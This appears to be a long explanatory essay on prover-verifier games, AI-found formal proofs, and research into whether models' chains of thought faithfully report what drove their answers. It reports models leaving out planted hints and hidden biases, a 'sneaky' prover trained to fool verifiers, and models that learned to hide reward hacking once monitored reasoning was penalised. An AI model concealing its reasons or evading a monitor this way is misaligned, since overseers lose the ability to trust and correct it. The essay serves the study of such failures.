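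One test of the game used small images made of red and blue squares, each containing one plus sign. The verifier had to name the colour of the plus but could see only part of the image, and the prover always argued for the same colour. The prover learned to send the position of the plus, and the verifier learned to look there. When the plus was the other colour, the prover sent the position of the most convincing patch it could find, and the verifier rejected it.

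Anil and colleagues then froze the verifier and kept training the prover to fool it. The verifier still rejected every false claim, and it rejected 99% of them when the researchers optimised the messages directly. A verifier trained with a prover that always cooperated rejected none. (The paper's tables label these figures "precision", but they must be the share of false claims rejected, which the captions call specificity. A verifier that accepts all the true claims can't have a precision of zero.) The position of the plus is easy to check, but it doesn't show how the prover found the plus.

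### A helpful prover and a sneaky one

In 2024 Kirchner and colleagues adapted the game to language models, using GPT-4-family models that are now long out of date. They trained the models in rounds on grade-school mathematics problems with known answers. The verifier was pre-trained with about a thousandth of the computing power used for the prover.

1. The prover writes several solutions to each problem, some right and some wrong.
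2. The verifier learns to give the right solutions higher scores than the wrong ones.
3. The prover learns to play two roles through reinforcement learning. In the *helpful* role, it earns a reward for right solutions that the verifier scores highly. In the *sneaky* role, it earns a reward for wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly.
4. The new solutions join the verifier's training data, and the next round starts with fresh copies of both models.

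The verifier therefore learns in each round from the tricks that fooled it in the previous one, and the sneaky prover has to find new ones.

To calculate the rewards, the researchers take a batch of solutions that the prover wrote to one problem in one role. Let V′ be the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for the batch. Let a be 1 if the solution suits the role, meaning that it is right for a helpful prover or wrong for a sneaky one, and −1 if it doesn't. The reward is

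a × V′ if V′ is above 0, and −1 otherwise

The table applies this rule to four solutions with invented scores, whose average is 1.

| Solution | Verifier's score | V′ | Reward in the helpful role | Reward in the sneaky role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong but very convincing | 3 | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| Right and fairly convincing | 2 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Right but unconvincing | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong and very unconvincing | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 |

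A prover in the helpful role receives the same penalty for a right answer with a poor argument as for a wrong answer with a worse argument. Training therefore pushes a prover with a correct hunch to find a convincing argument for it, whether or not that argument reflects what produced the hunch.

Kirchner and colleagues also tried a rule that put being right ahead of being convincing, but it worked less well. They think the helpful and sneaky provers quickly settled into different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without learning to find mistakes.

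### What people could check in 45 seconds

The researchers tested whether solutions that a small model could check would also be easier for people to check. They gave 75 people up to 45 seconds to judge each solution and collected 15,983 judgements, leaving out four people who did no better than chance.

OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that training the prover only to get correct answers made its solutions harder to check. The solutions grew longer, solved the same problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible, even when the answer was right. People made nearly twice as many errors when checking these solutions as when checking less optimised ones.

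With the helpful prover, people judged solutions faster and more accurately each round. By the end they could judge its solutions about as well as those of the starting model, which had learned from human-written mathematics but solved far fewer problems. The game seems to have preserved the legibility of human-style solutions, rather than improved it, while the model got better at mathematics.

People also became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions as the rounds went on. This evidence is much weaker, because it comes from a pilot study with only ten people, who had a minute for each solution. They saw the rounds in order over a month, and Kirchner and colleagues suspect that learning or fatigue affected the results. Practice should have made people better at spotting mistakes in the later rounds, but fatigue alone could have caused the decline.

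OpenAI's examples show how the mistakes changed. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover correctly worked out that Shawna is 9, then wrote that 5 × 9 = 36. In the third round, its arithmetic was correct, but it multiplied Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3, which made Shawna 15 and her father 75. A reader can catch the first mistake just by checking the multiplication, but has to go back to the question to catch the second.

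This experiment tested whether people could judge the reasoning they were shown, not whether that reasoning had produced the answer. The benefit also depended on the size of the verifier. Training worked when the verifier had used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. When the verifier had used only a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the solutions degenerated into repetitive nonsense. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover solved problems well but its solutions were hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out that they chose poor settings for these sizes. They also suggest that a very weak verifier may be unable to check the work, and that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself.

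### The legibility tax

The helpful prover was less accurate than the model trained only for correct answers, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call the *legibility tax*. OpenAI reports that the game produced about half the improvement that training for correctness alone did. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) give the accuracies as 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the model trained only for correctness.

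The legibility tax may arise partly because the prover had to use the same written steps to work out the answer and to convince the verifier. Kirchner and colleagues suggested letting a model reason however it likes, then training a second model to turn that reasoning into a proof that people can follow. They also worried that training a model's reasoning to look good might teach it to hide its intentions.

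A separate writer would not remove the other restrictions they describe. Their method needs problems with known answers, at least during training, and subjects in which people can justify their conclusions in words. Their example of something people can't justify this way is recognising a face, which Polanyi also used to illustrate tacit knowledge.

### A solver and a translator

Kim and Lee built a version of the two-model system. The *solver* learns only to get correct answers. The *translator* reads the solver's working and rewrites it for the verifier. A sneaky translator also sees the correct answer and tries to write a convincing solution that ends with a wrong answer.

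Let s(x) be the solver's solution to problem x, and let τ(s(x)) be the translator's version of it. The verifier's verdict v is 1 if it accepts a solution and 0 if it rejects it. Kim and Lee call the translator *faithful* if τ(s(x)) always ends with the same answer as s(x). They call it *checkable* if there is a verifier with two properties:

- Completeness: if τ(s(x)) ends with the right answer, then v(x, τ(s(x))) = 1.
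- Soundness: if any text z ends with a wrong answer, then v(x, z) = 0.

Kirchner and colleagues' definition of completeness also requires the prover to get every answer right. Kim and Lee removed this requirement because a model can give checkable solutions to some problems and be wrong about others.

Their theorem concerns the game in which the verifier commits first. The verifier and the two translators are in equilibrium exactly when the faithful translator really is faithful and the verifier is complete and sound. This result describes ideal players, since soundness must hold for every possible text and a small neural network is unlikely to achieve that. The theorem also doesn't require the steps of a translation to be valid, because "right" and "wrong" refer only to the final answer.

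The solver and translator started as copies of a Llama model with seven billion parameters, and the verifier was a Qwen model with 1.5 billion. Kim and Lee tested them on 1,024 grade-school math problems.

| System | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correct answers | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Single prover trained in the ordinary game | 22.3% |

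The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so translation barely reduced accuracy. But this was an easy test, because the translator's prompt included the solver's final answer and an instruction to end with it. The comparison with the ordinary game also unfairly favors the new method, because the single prover could not reason before writing its proof. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this may be another major cause of the prover's low score.

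The researchers judge from samples that the translations became shorter and better structured, but they didn't test whether people found them easier to check. We therefore know that the system avoided the loss of accuracy, but not how much more legible the translations became. In one sample problem, a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the question is how many it lent in total. After eight rounds of training, the translator wrote down 42 for yesterday and 3 × 42 = 126 for today, then answered 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translator wrote essentially the same two steps and answered 126. Training had removed the addition, the one step that would have shown a reader why 168 was right and 126 was wrong.

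### What is the translator faithful to?

Kim and Lee's definition of "faithful" is much weaker than the usual one, since it requires only the same final answer, not a true report of the grounds behind it. They instructed the translator to use the solver's reasoning but didn't reward it for doing so.

Suppose a solver has to find two numbers that add up to 23 and multiply to 120. It writes that it will try 8 and 15, notes that 8 + 15 = 23 and 8 × 15 = 120, and gives those as its answer. The translator turns this into a derivation:

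1. Let one number be x. The other is then 23 − x.
2. Their product is 120, so x(23 − x) = 120, which rearranges to x² − 23x + 120 = 0.
3. This factorises as (x − 8)(x − 15) = 0.
4. So x is 8 or 15, and the two numbers are 8 and 15.

The translation is better mathematics than the original because it also proves that no other pair of numbers works. It counts as faithful under Kim and Lee's definition, even though the solver made a lucky guess and never wrote down an equation.

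The difference matters if an overseer uses the translation to predict what the solver can do. If the product were 121 instead of 120, the two numbers would be about 8.15 and 14.85, and a solver that tries pairs of whole numbers would never find them. But someone who had read the derivation would expect the solver to succeed again with the same method.

A more careful translator would have kept the guess, but the reader still wouldn't know why the solver tried 8 and 15 first. The solver might have seen them together many times in problems about the right triangle with sides of 8, 15 and 17. If it didn't write this down, the translator couldn't have found it in the text.

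Researchers could check whether a translation depends on the solver's reasoning by giving the translator two solutions that reach the same answer in different ways. If both translations are the same, the translator is probably writing its own argument. This test wouldn't reveal anything the solver left out of its solution.

If the solver can't state its grounds at all, the translator has almost nothing to translate. Rewarding the translator for being convincing would then encourage it to make up reasons, as in debate training.

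### A proof that computers can check

Mathematicians can now use a verifier far more reliable than a small language model. Lean, a proof language, accepts a proof only if each step follows from the axioms and earlier results. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis concerns how the primes are distributed, and mathematicians had been trying to prove it for more than 150 years.

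The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis was 17 million lines long. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, estimates that this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several separately written checkers had accepted it. Two of these checkers have a formal proof, relative to set theory, that they can't accept a false proof.

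This is much stronger than anything a prover-verifier game has achieved. To learn whether the hypothesis is true, a person has to understand the statement and trust the checkers, but doesn't have to read the argument.

The argument is harder to read than to check. Alpöge didn't publish a version in ordinary mathematical language. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge said a written version would run to more than 250,000 pages, then admitted he was joking and gave the real figure as about 60,000. He also wrote of the proof's contents, "I bet most is unnecessary in the end".

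On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, released a rewritten proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis in about 76,000 lines, less than 1/200 the length of the original. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, checked both versions and found no errors. The shorter proof also has a "readable edition" of about 300,000 lines. Making the proof easier for people to read took roughly four times as much code, so length is a poor measure of legibility.

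Even the readable edition is computer code. Rubinstein has been writing a guide in the style of ordinary number theory, with help from several AI models. The 22 November draft is 265 pages long and covers only the original hypothesis, not the generalised one that the Lean proof also establishes. It reduces the main inequality to thirteen hypotheses and doesn't fully prove any of them. The Lean proof leaves no doubt that the result is true, but two days after its release, people still had no complete explanation they could follow.

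Kirchner and colleagues were surprised that training solutions to be checkable by small language models also made them easier for people to check. The training likely helped people because small models read ordinary prose and, like people in a hurry, have trouble following long or confusing arguments. A Lean checker has no such trouble, so a proof doesn't have to be short or clear to pass. If developers want checkable solutions to be readable too, they probably need a verifier that has trouble with the same things people do.

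Some philosophers think a proof nobody understands isn't really a proof. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof should be intelligible, shareable among mathematicians, and a source of insight. They point out that human proofs often contain gaps, unstated assumptions and small mistakes. On their view, a human proof with a few gaps can give people insight that a flawless formal one can't. This is a good argument for writing the explanation, but it gives no reason to doubt the theorem.

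Neither the code nor a good explanation of it would necessarily show how Claude found the proof. Some of what we know about that comes from Alpöge's announcement, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Alpöge had worked out how to combine two ideas in a simplified setting and guided Claude to a similar situation in the real problem. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

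Alpöge's main example is a weighted sum over primes and their powers up to some size X. The proof applies an operation called a theta lift many times in a row, and Claude suggested applying it √X times, which is 1,000 times if X is a million. Alpöge connects this to an older argument by the mathematician Stepanov, in which multiplicity plays the role that the lifts play here. He says the suggestion would astonish mathematicians, then asks what else the number of lifts could have been.

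This is a mathematician's explanation of why the suggestion makes sense, and it may not be how Claude arrived at it. The checkers confirm that the finished argument works. In the same way, anyone can check that house 204 solves the street puzzle without knowing how Ramanujan thought of his continued fraction.

A developer can publish a record of the discovery alongside the proof. Anthropic did something like this for an earlier project, in which Claude took about eleven days to write a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* gives a timeline of the work and verbatim excerpts from Claude's written reasoning. Such excerpts could show mathematicians the approaches Claude tried and abandoned, which a finished proof leaves out. But a Lean checker can't confirm that the written reasoning led Claude to the proof.

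## Does a written chain of thought show what produced the answer?

We can learn how a model found a proof from the written reasoning published with it only if that reasoning contributed to the discovery. Many researchers assume that chains of thought are informative in this way. Barez and colleagues examined 1,000 papers from a single year that used chains of thought and found that 244 also treated them as a way to interpret the model. Among papers on medical AI, 16 of 42 did.

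Researchers test the assumption by changing something and checking whether the answer and the explanation change with it. They can plant a hint in the question, damage the written reasoning, or alter one fact about the case.

### Planting a hint

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced the hint test in 2023. They added something irrelevant to a question, such as a user's guess at the answer, or worked examples in which the right option was always A. The models' answers shifted towards the hint, but their written reasoning gave other grounds.

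1. The model answers a multiple-choice question.
2. It answers the question again, with a hint pointing to a different option.
3. Researchers keep only the cases in which the answer moved to the hinted option.
4. A judge, usually another model, decides whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues gave models six kinds of hint, including a user's opinion, an answer hidden in data about the question, and grading code that revealed the answer. When a hint changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

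Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave the same six kinds of hint to 12 models whose weights are public. Each model answered 498 questions seven times, once without a hint and once with each kind, which makes 41,832 answers. Of the 35,856 answers with a hint, 10,276 (29%) moved to the hinted option. By one count, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 7,161 of these:

7,161/10,276 = 69.7%

That leaves 3,115 cases, about 9% of all answers with a hint, in which the hint changed the answer but the reasoning contained no acknowledgment of this. The rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and depended more on the model's family and training than on its size.

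These figures depend on the method used to classify the cases. Young reports that three methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The methods agreed least on hints in which the user suggests an answer, where two of them agreed barely more often than chance. This may be why studies disagree about such hints. Young found that models acknowledged them less often than most other kinds, while *Unspoken Hints* reports that these hints encouraged open acknowledgement.

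Some of the answers that change after a hint is added would have changed anyway. In an invented example, a hint is added to 100 questions with four options each, and 30 answers change to the hinted option while 10 change to the two remaining options. The model seems to switch to any given option about 5 times in 100 regardless of the hint, so the hint probably caused only 25 of the 30 changes. If 10 chains of thought acknowledge the hint, the acknowledgment rate is 10 in 25, or 40%, not 10 in 30. Yanda Chen and colleagues corrected their rates in this way. The correction assumes that changes unrelated to the hint are spread evenly across the options. This is doubtful when the hint points to the right answer, because a model that reconsiders a question may find that answer without the hint.

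Newer models tend to follow wrong hints less often, so researchers have fewer cases to count. Some companies also show outsiders only a summary of a model's reasoning, which may leave out a hint the model mentioned.

### Can't say or doesn't say?

A planted hint is easy to put into words ("the user suggested C"), so difficulty of expression doesn't explain why a model leaves it out. But the model may not have detected that the hint affected it. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers could see which stockings were on the right, yet denied that position had influenced them. The basic hint test can't distinguish a model that hasn't detected the influence from one that has detected it and withholds it.

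Comparing a model's thinking with its final answer helps a little. Young searched for keywords about the hints and found them in about 87.5% of the models' thinking but only 28.6% of their final answers. He concludes that models recognise the hints' influence internally and suppress it in what they show the user. The claim that they recognise the influence seems too strong, since a model can mention a hint without realising that it mattered. But the models clearly could mention the hints, and they often left them out of the final answer.

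Young also cites a study by Cornish and Rogers of 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. A general inability to mention hints wouldn't produce such a difference. One possible explanation is that a model has to argue against a bad hint but can use a good one without mentioning it.

*Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* lists some ways that training could teach models to leave things out. For example, people who rate answers may dislike an admission that the model relied on a stereotype. But the paper also suggests asking why a model would mention anything at all in its chain of thought. If training rewards only correct answers, the model learns to write whatever helps it get them. Writing "the user suggested C" doesn't help, so the model could leave it out even if nothing taught it to hide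 it.

### Damaging the reasoning

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model uses its written steps. They cut a chain of thought short after each sentence and asked the model for its answer each time. They also inserted a mistake into one step, let the model continue from there, and checked whether the final answer changed.

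In one question, 30% of the people in an imaginary country own a television, and 24% of those own at least four. The model multiplied 0.3 by 0.24 and correctly chose 7.2%. The researchers then changed 24% to 20% in the model's reasoning. The model then calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67%. The paper describes this as the closest option, but 7.2% is slightly closer. The model abandoned a right answer when the text changed, so it was clearly relying on the text.

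The table shows results for four of the eight question sets. The last column is an average over all the places where the researchers cut the text.

| Questions | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Answers changed by cutting the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems | 28% | 43% | 44% |
| Logic from a civil service exam | 42% | 43% | 26% |
| Choosing how a text continues | 71% | 66% | 12% |
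| Easy school science | 96% | 96% | 2% |

The model's answers depended on its written steps for algebra, but hardly at all for easy science questions. Its answers to the logic questions also depended on the steps, even though the steps hardly improved its accuracy. Larger models' answers depended less on their reasoning. On seven of the eight question sets, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than a 175-billion-parameter model did. Larger models' answers also depended less on the reasoning in addition problems, as did all the models' answers when the sums were easier.

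Two further checks tested whether writing out the reasoning helped in ways a reader couldn't see. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots didn't improve accuracy, so the model wasn't just using the extra time to compute something else. Having another model reword the reasoning made little difference, so the model probably wasn't encoding hidden information in the exact wording. These results are for models from 2023, and newer ones may differ.

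If cutting the written reasoning doesn't change the answer, the model could have answered without it, but the reasoning may still be accurate. Someone who adds 36 and 59 in their head and then writes out the method they used has described it accurately, even though they didn't need to write it down to get the answer. Conversely, a model may depend on a written step for reasons other than the ones it gives. Lanham and colleagues make both points and acknowledge that they had no independent way to see the model's real reasoning. Their tests measure whether the model uses what it wrote, not what it left out, so they can't distinguish a model that cannot state its grounds from one that does not.

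### Changing one fact about an applicant

Hint tests use influences that researchers planted. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) used an automatic method to look for unplanted ones in decisions about loans, university admissions and job interviews.

1. A language model reads a few applications and proposes attributes that might affect the decision, such as the applicant's religion.
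2. For each attribute, a model writes two versions of every application, one that emphasises the attribute and one that removes or reverses it.
3. The model being tested decides on both versions.
4. A statistical test compares how many decisions flip in each direction. Random flips should roughly cancel out.
5. A judge reads the reasoning wherever the decision flipped. If it cites the attribute in more than 30% of these cases, the method discards the attribute, because the model does mention it.

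One pair of loan applications differed only in a sentence about religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one, treating the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem, and approved the other, finding that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Neither explanation cited religion, and someone who read only one of them would have had no reason to object.

The table shows how many of the seven models each unmentioned factor influenced.

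| Decision | Factor that helped the applicant | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Job interview | Being a woman | 5 |
| Job interview | A name or affiliation associated with Black people | 5 |
| Job interview | Speaking Spanish | 1 |
| Loan | Being a woman | 5 |
| Loan | Good English | 3 |
| Loan | A formal tone | 2 |
| Loan | Belonging to an ethnic minority | 2 |
| Loan | Belonging to a minority religion | 1 |
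| University place | Belonging to an ethnic minority | 4 |
| University place | Being a woman | 3 |

The effects were small, at most about six percentage points. Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic shift, fair or not, and some of these factors might be defensible. Some edits could also have changed more than the intended attribute, and a quality check removed 42% of the proposed attributes for this reason.

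The evidence that these factors mattered is stronger than the evidence that the models never admitted it. Religion raised Claude's approval rate by 3.7 points over 2,500 applications, a net gain of about 92 approvals. The reported p-value implies that roughly 350 decisions flipped, about 220 in favour of minority religions and 130 against. Random flips go both ways, so religion may have caused only about 90 of the 350. Claude's reasoning cited religion in 12.4% of the flips, or around 43. If religion caused all 43, Claude admitted its influence in almost half of those 90 cases. That is unlikely, but the true rate at which Claude admits religion's influence could still be well above 12.4%.

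The method can also miss the most misleading explanations, because it counts an attribute as mentioned even if the model dismisses it as irrelevant. Grok 4.1 Fast, which discussed demographic details far more than the other models, sometimes described them as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". If a model wrote this but the details still affected its decision, its explanation would be false and the method wouldn't flag it.

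To check their method, the researchers instructed a model to favour certain applicants and hide that it was doing so. The method caught 34 of 40 such biases. The model could have stated these biases but did not, since the instruction specified what they were. The method reported them in the same way as the biases of ordinary models, which might not have been able to state theirs, so it detects that a factor is missing from the explanation but not why.

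Still, this test can identify a factor even when the reasoner can't report it, just as the researchers worked out which signs the nurses had noticed. But someone has to think of the factor first and be able to add or remove it. A language model can propose "religion" or "formal tone", but not a faint pattern across thousands of examples that nobody has a name for.

### Does silence make an explanation unfaithful?

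Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests don't distinguish false explanations from incomplete ones. A network carries out many computations in parallel, and a few sentences can't include them all. An explanation might leave out the hint and still be accurate in what it includes.

The usual result held for three small models, where at least 80% of the chains of thought that went along with a hint didn't mention it. But in many settings, replacing the text of these silent chains of thought with "..." changed more than 20% of the answers, so the models were using what they had written. Another test makes the model unlearn a single reasoning step and checks whether its answer changes. For one Llama model, at least half of the silent chains of thought that this test could assess contained a step that changed the answer when unlearned.

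They also asked whether a model that omits the hint once would mention it on another attempt. If n attempts follow the hint and c of them mention it, the chance that at least one of k randomly chosen attempts mentions it is

1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. For one model and a hint attributed to a Stanford professor, this chance came close to 90% with 16 attempts.

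If each attempt had only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 attempts would be about 89%, but an overseer who reads one explanation would still miss the hint most of the time. Still, if the model sometimes names the professor as a reason, it can put that influence into words, and its silence on other attempts is a case of "does not state". With hints hidden in data or marked by black squares, more attempts hardly helped the small models. This might mean that they couldn't report those hints, or only that they very rarely did.

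The strongest part of the argument concerns how a hint reaches the answer. It might act directly, or change the reasoning, which then changes the answer. To separate these routes, Zaman and Srivastava mix questions and reasoning from different runs. Let x be the question and c the reasoning the model wrote for it. Let x′ be the question with a hint and c′ the reasoning written for that version, which doesn't mention the hint. If p is the probability of the hinted answer, the two effects are the averages of

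direct effect = p(x′, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, c′) − p(x, c)

The following probabilities are invented.

| Question | Reasoning | Probability of the hinted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Without the hint | Written without the hint | 10% |
| With the hint | Written without the hint | 30% |
| Without the hint | Written with the hint | 40% |

Here the direct effect is 20 points and the indirect effect is 30. The reasoning pushes the model towards the hinted answer even after the hint is removed. Zaman and Srivastava found significant indirect effects for all three small models with the professor's hint. So the reasoning that didn't mention the hint was at least partly a cause of the answer, not just an excuse added afterwards.

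This is a good reason not to dismiss every chain of thought that omits an influence on the answer. But suppose the professor's opinion leads a model to write a page of physics in favour of option C, and the physics then leads it to choose C. Both the opinion and the physics are part of the grounds for the answer. A reader who knows only about the physics won't expect the model to switch to B when the professor changes his mind. Whether we call the page unfaithful or incomplete, it omits the professor's influence, which is what an overseer most needs to know about.

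The study also has a weak judge. Its labels matched the researchers' 80% of the time, but only 36% of the chains of thought it labeled as mentioning the hint actually did, and it detected only 31% of the real mentions. The researchers repeated the two tests of whether the text mattered on cases that contained no words from the hint, and their findings held.

### When the steps have to be written down

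If a hint says "the answer is C", a model can copy it without writing any reasoning. If the hint instead says that the answer's position is the remainder when 7 × 13 + 4 is divided by 4, the model may need to work it out in writing, where an overseer can see it. *Unspoken Hints* reports a similar pattern, in which models often mentioned hints written as equations but used plain answers without mentioning them.

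In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported experiments suggesting that chains of thought may contain enough information for monitoring, even if they are incomplete. METR recommends treating a chain of thought as a scratchpad for planning and remembering earlier steps, not as the model's story about itself. Scott Emmons and colleagues made a related distinction in 2025 between reasoning that justifies an answer and reasoning that computes it. When a task is hard enough to require written steps, the model is less able to leave them out.

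This fits the finding by Lanham and colleagues that models ignored their written reasoning on easy questions and used it on hard ones. It also means that which questions count as hard keeps changing as models improve, since a stronger model can do more without writing out its reasoning.

This is encouraging for an overseer worried about sabotage, because a complicated plan probably needs a scratchpad. It helps much less with intuitive judgements, such as recognising a husky or sensing that a baby is ill. These take no written steps, so we have no reason to expect their grounds to appear in the text. Even when a task does require reasoning, the model might choose its approach on a hunch and write down only the working that follows. Arcuschin and colleagues make the more general point that a chain of thought can be necessary for an answer without containing all the information behind it.

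### Making the model depend on its steps

If models are more likely to write down the steps they need to reach an answer, developers can try to make those steps necessary. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, had a model break each question into smaller ones. For example, to find out whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore, the model asks when each band formed, gets 1996 and 2004, and answers yes.

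In the stricter version of the method, the model answers each subquestion in a separate conversation that doesn't include the original question. If a user has suggested that Paramore came first, the model doesn't see the suggestion while looking up the dates. In the looser version, everything happens in one conversation.

| | Ordinary chain of thought | Subquestions in one conversation | Subquestions in separate conversations |
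|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers changed by a mistake in the reasoning | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost when the user suggests a wrong answer | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

Both versions made the model rely more on its written steps. But in the single-conversation version, a user's wrong suggestion did even more damage than with an ordinary chain of thought, and the reasoning still never mentioned it. So a model can depend heavily on biased steps. Separate conversations worked much better because they kept the suggestion away from most of the reasoning. Some influence remained, probably because the model sees the original question again when it combines the answers.

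This method makes the stated steps a larger part of the real grounds, which reduces the need for a report. It doesn't test whether the model could have reported the suggestion. Accuracy fell by about four percentage points. Radhakrishnan and colleagues observed that some subquestions made no sense without their context, which explains part of the loss. The loss could be greater in tasks that depend on an overall impression. If one of the subquestions is "Does the baby look ill?", the answer is still unexplained.

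### What happens when reasoning is trained to look good?

Chains of thought often reveal cheating, so developers may want to penalise a model for writing about it. OpenAI tried this in *CoT Monitoring* (2025). The monitor, GPT-4o, caught a stronger model cheating on programming tasks far better by reading its reasoning than by looking only at its actions and outputs. When OpenAI made the monitor's verdict part of the reward, a small amount of training produced a more capable and better-behaved model. With more training, models learned to hide their intentions and the monitor lost its value, as Mowshowitz's *The Most Forbidden Technique* recounts.

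Google's small experimental run, in which the share of unmentioned reward hacks rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, also put training pressure on the written reasoning. According to Google's safety report, as quoted by Cheng, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent during training, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%.

Suppose that the number of hacks also rose by 26%, so that for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end.

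| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks | 100 | 126 |
| Hacks the model didn't mention | 11 | 46 |
| Hacks the model mentioned | 89 | 80 |

On these figures, silent hacks quadrupled. Admitted hacks fell by only a tenth while hacking words fell by 61%, so the model may also have been admitting hacks in fewer or vaguer words. Someone who monitored only those words would have thought that cheating had fallen by more than half, when it had increased.

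In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks at about the same rate, which suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the change. This looks like a case of "does not state", but we can't be sure the model could still describe its hacks. Once a model stops writing about a shortcut, the counts look the same whether it still thinks about the shortcut in some other form or has come to take it automatically, with nothing left to report.

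A model can also learn to leave out what produced its answer when training puts no pressure on its written reasoning. Yanda Chen and colleagues trained models on tasks where following a hint earned a reward even if the answer was wrong. The models learned to use the hints but mentioned them less than 2% of the time. Rewarding only the outcome therefore adds no incentive to conceal the grounds for an answer, but it doesn't ensure that the model states them.

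Any method that rewards reasoning for how it looks, including one meant to make reasoning legible, lets the model earn the reward by changing either what it does or only what it writes. Changing only what it writes is often easier.

Debate training in the Google DeepMind experiments partly avoided this by hiding the chain of thought from the judge and rewarding only the visible solution. Kim and Lee use a separate solver and translator, which also frees the original reasoning from pressure to look convincing. The overseer then has a record of reasoning that wasn't trained to please them. The separation may be incomplete, however. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* suggests that training a model's visible answers would presumably affect its private reasoning too, since one network writes both.

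## Can models be trained to report grounds they leave unsaid?

Training can teach a model to stop writing about its shortcuts, so researchers have also tried training models to report them. Some of this work tries to make a model mention a factor it could easily name, such as a hint in the question. More ambitious experiments try to teach models to describe processes they learned from examples and never saw described in words. Researchers usually know or can measure what influenced the answer, so they can test whether a report is faithful as well as whether the answer is right.

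### Learning to mention a hint

Turpin, Arditi and colleagues trained a small Llama model to report when a hint had influenced it (*Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, 2025).

1. The researchers use a hint test to find cases in which a hint led the model to a wrong answer but the reasoning didn't mention it.
2. Another model takes the reasoning written without the hint and edits it as little as possible, so that it admits to following the hint and ends with the wrong answer.
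3. The Llama model learns to imitate the edited reasoning.

The researchers then tested whether the habit would survive reinforcement learning that rewards cheating. The model earned a reward of 1 for giving the hinted wrong answer, or the correct answer when there was no hint, and 0 otherwise. Mentioning the hint earned nothing extra. For comparison, they gave the same reinforcement learning to a copy with no preparation and to another that had first learned to ignore hints.

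The table shows results for five kinds of hint that didn't appear in the preparation. The last column is the share of all answers that followed a hint without mentioning it.

| Preparation | Answers that follow the hint | Share of these that mention it | Undetected cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Over 99% | 11% | 88% |
| Learning to ignore hints | Over 99% | 1% | 99% |
| Learning to mention hints | Over 99% | 94% | 6% |

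Before reinforcement learning, training the model to ignore hints led to less undetected cheating (2.5%) than training it to mention them (6%). But the reward for following hints quickly undid the training to ignore them. That reward didn't conflict with mentioning hints, and the share of admissions rose from 43% to 94%. Turpin and colleagues think cheating was easier for the model to learn when it reasoned openly about the hint.

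By the end of the reinforcement learning, hints determined nearly every answer, so a model that mentioned every hint it saw would have scored at least 94%. The score therefore doesn't show that the model could tell when a hint had influenced it. The model was more discriminating before the reinforcement learning, when it falsely claimed an influence in only about 3% of the cases where the hint made no difference. Its admissions also became less informative, shrinking to remarks like "I notice I have a hint that the correct answer is C", which don't reveal what it would have answered without the hint.

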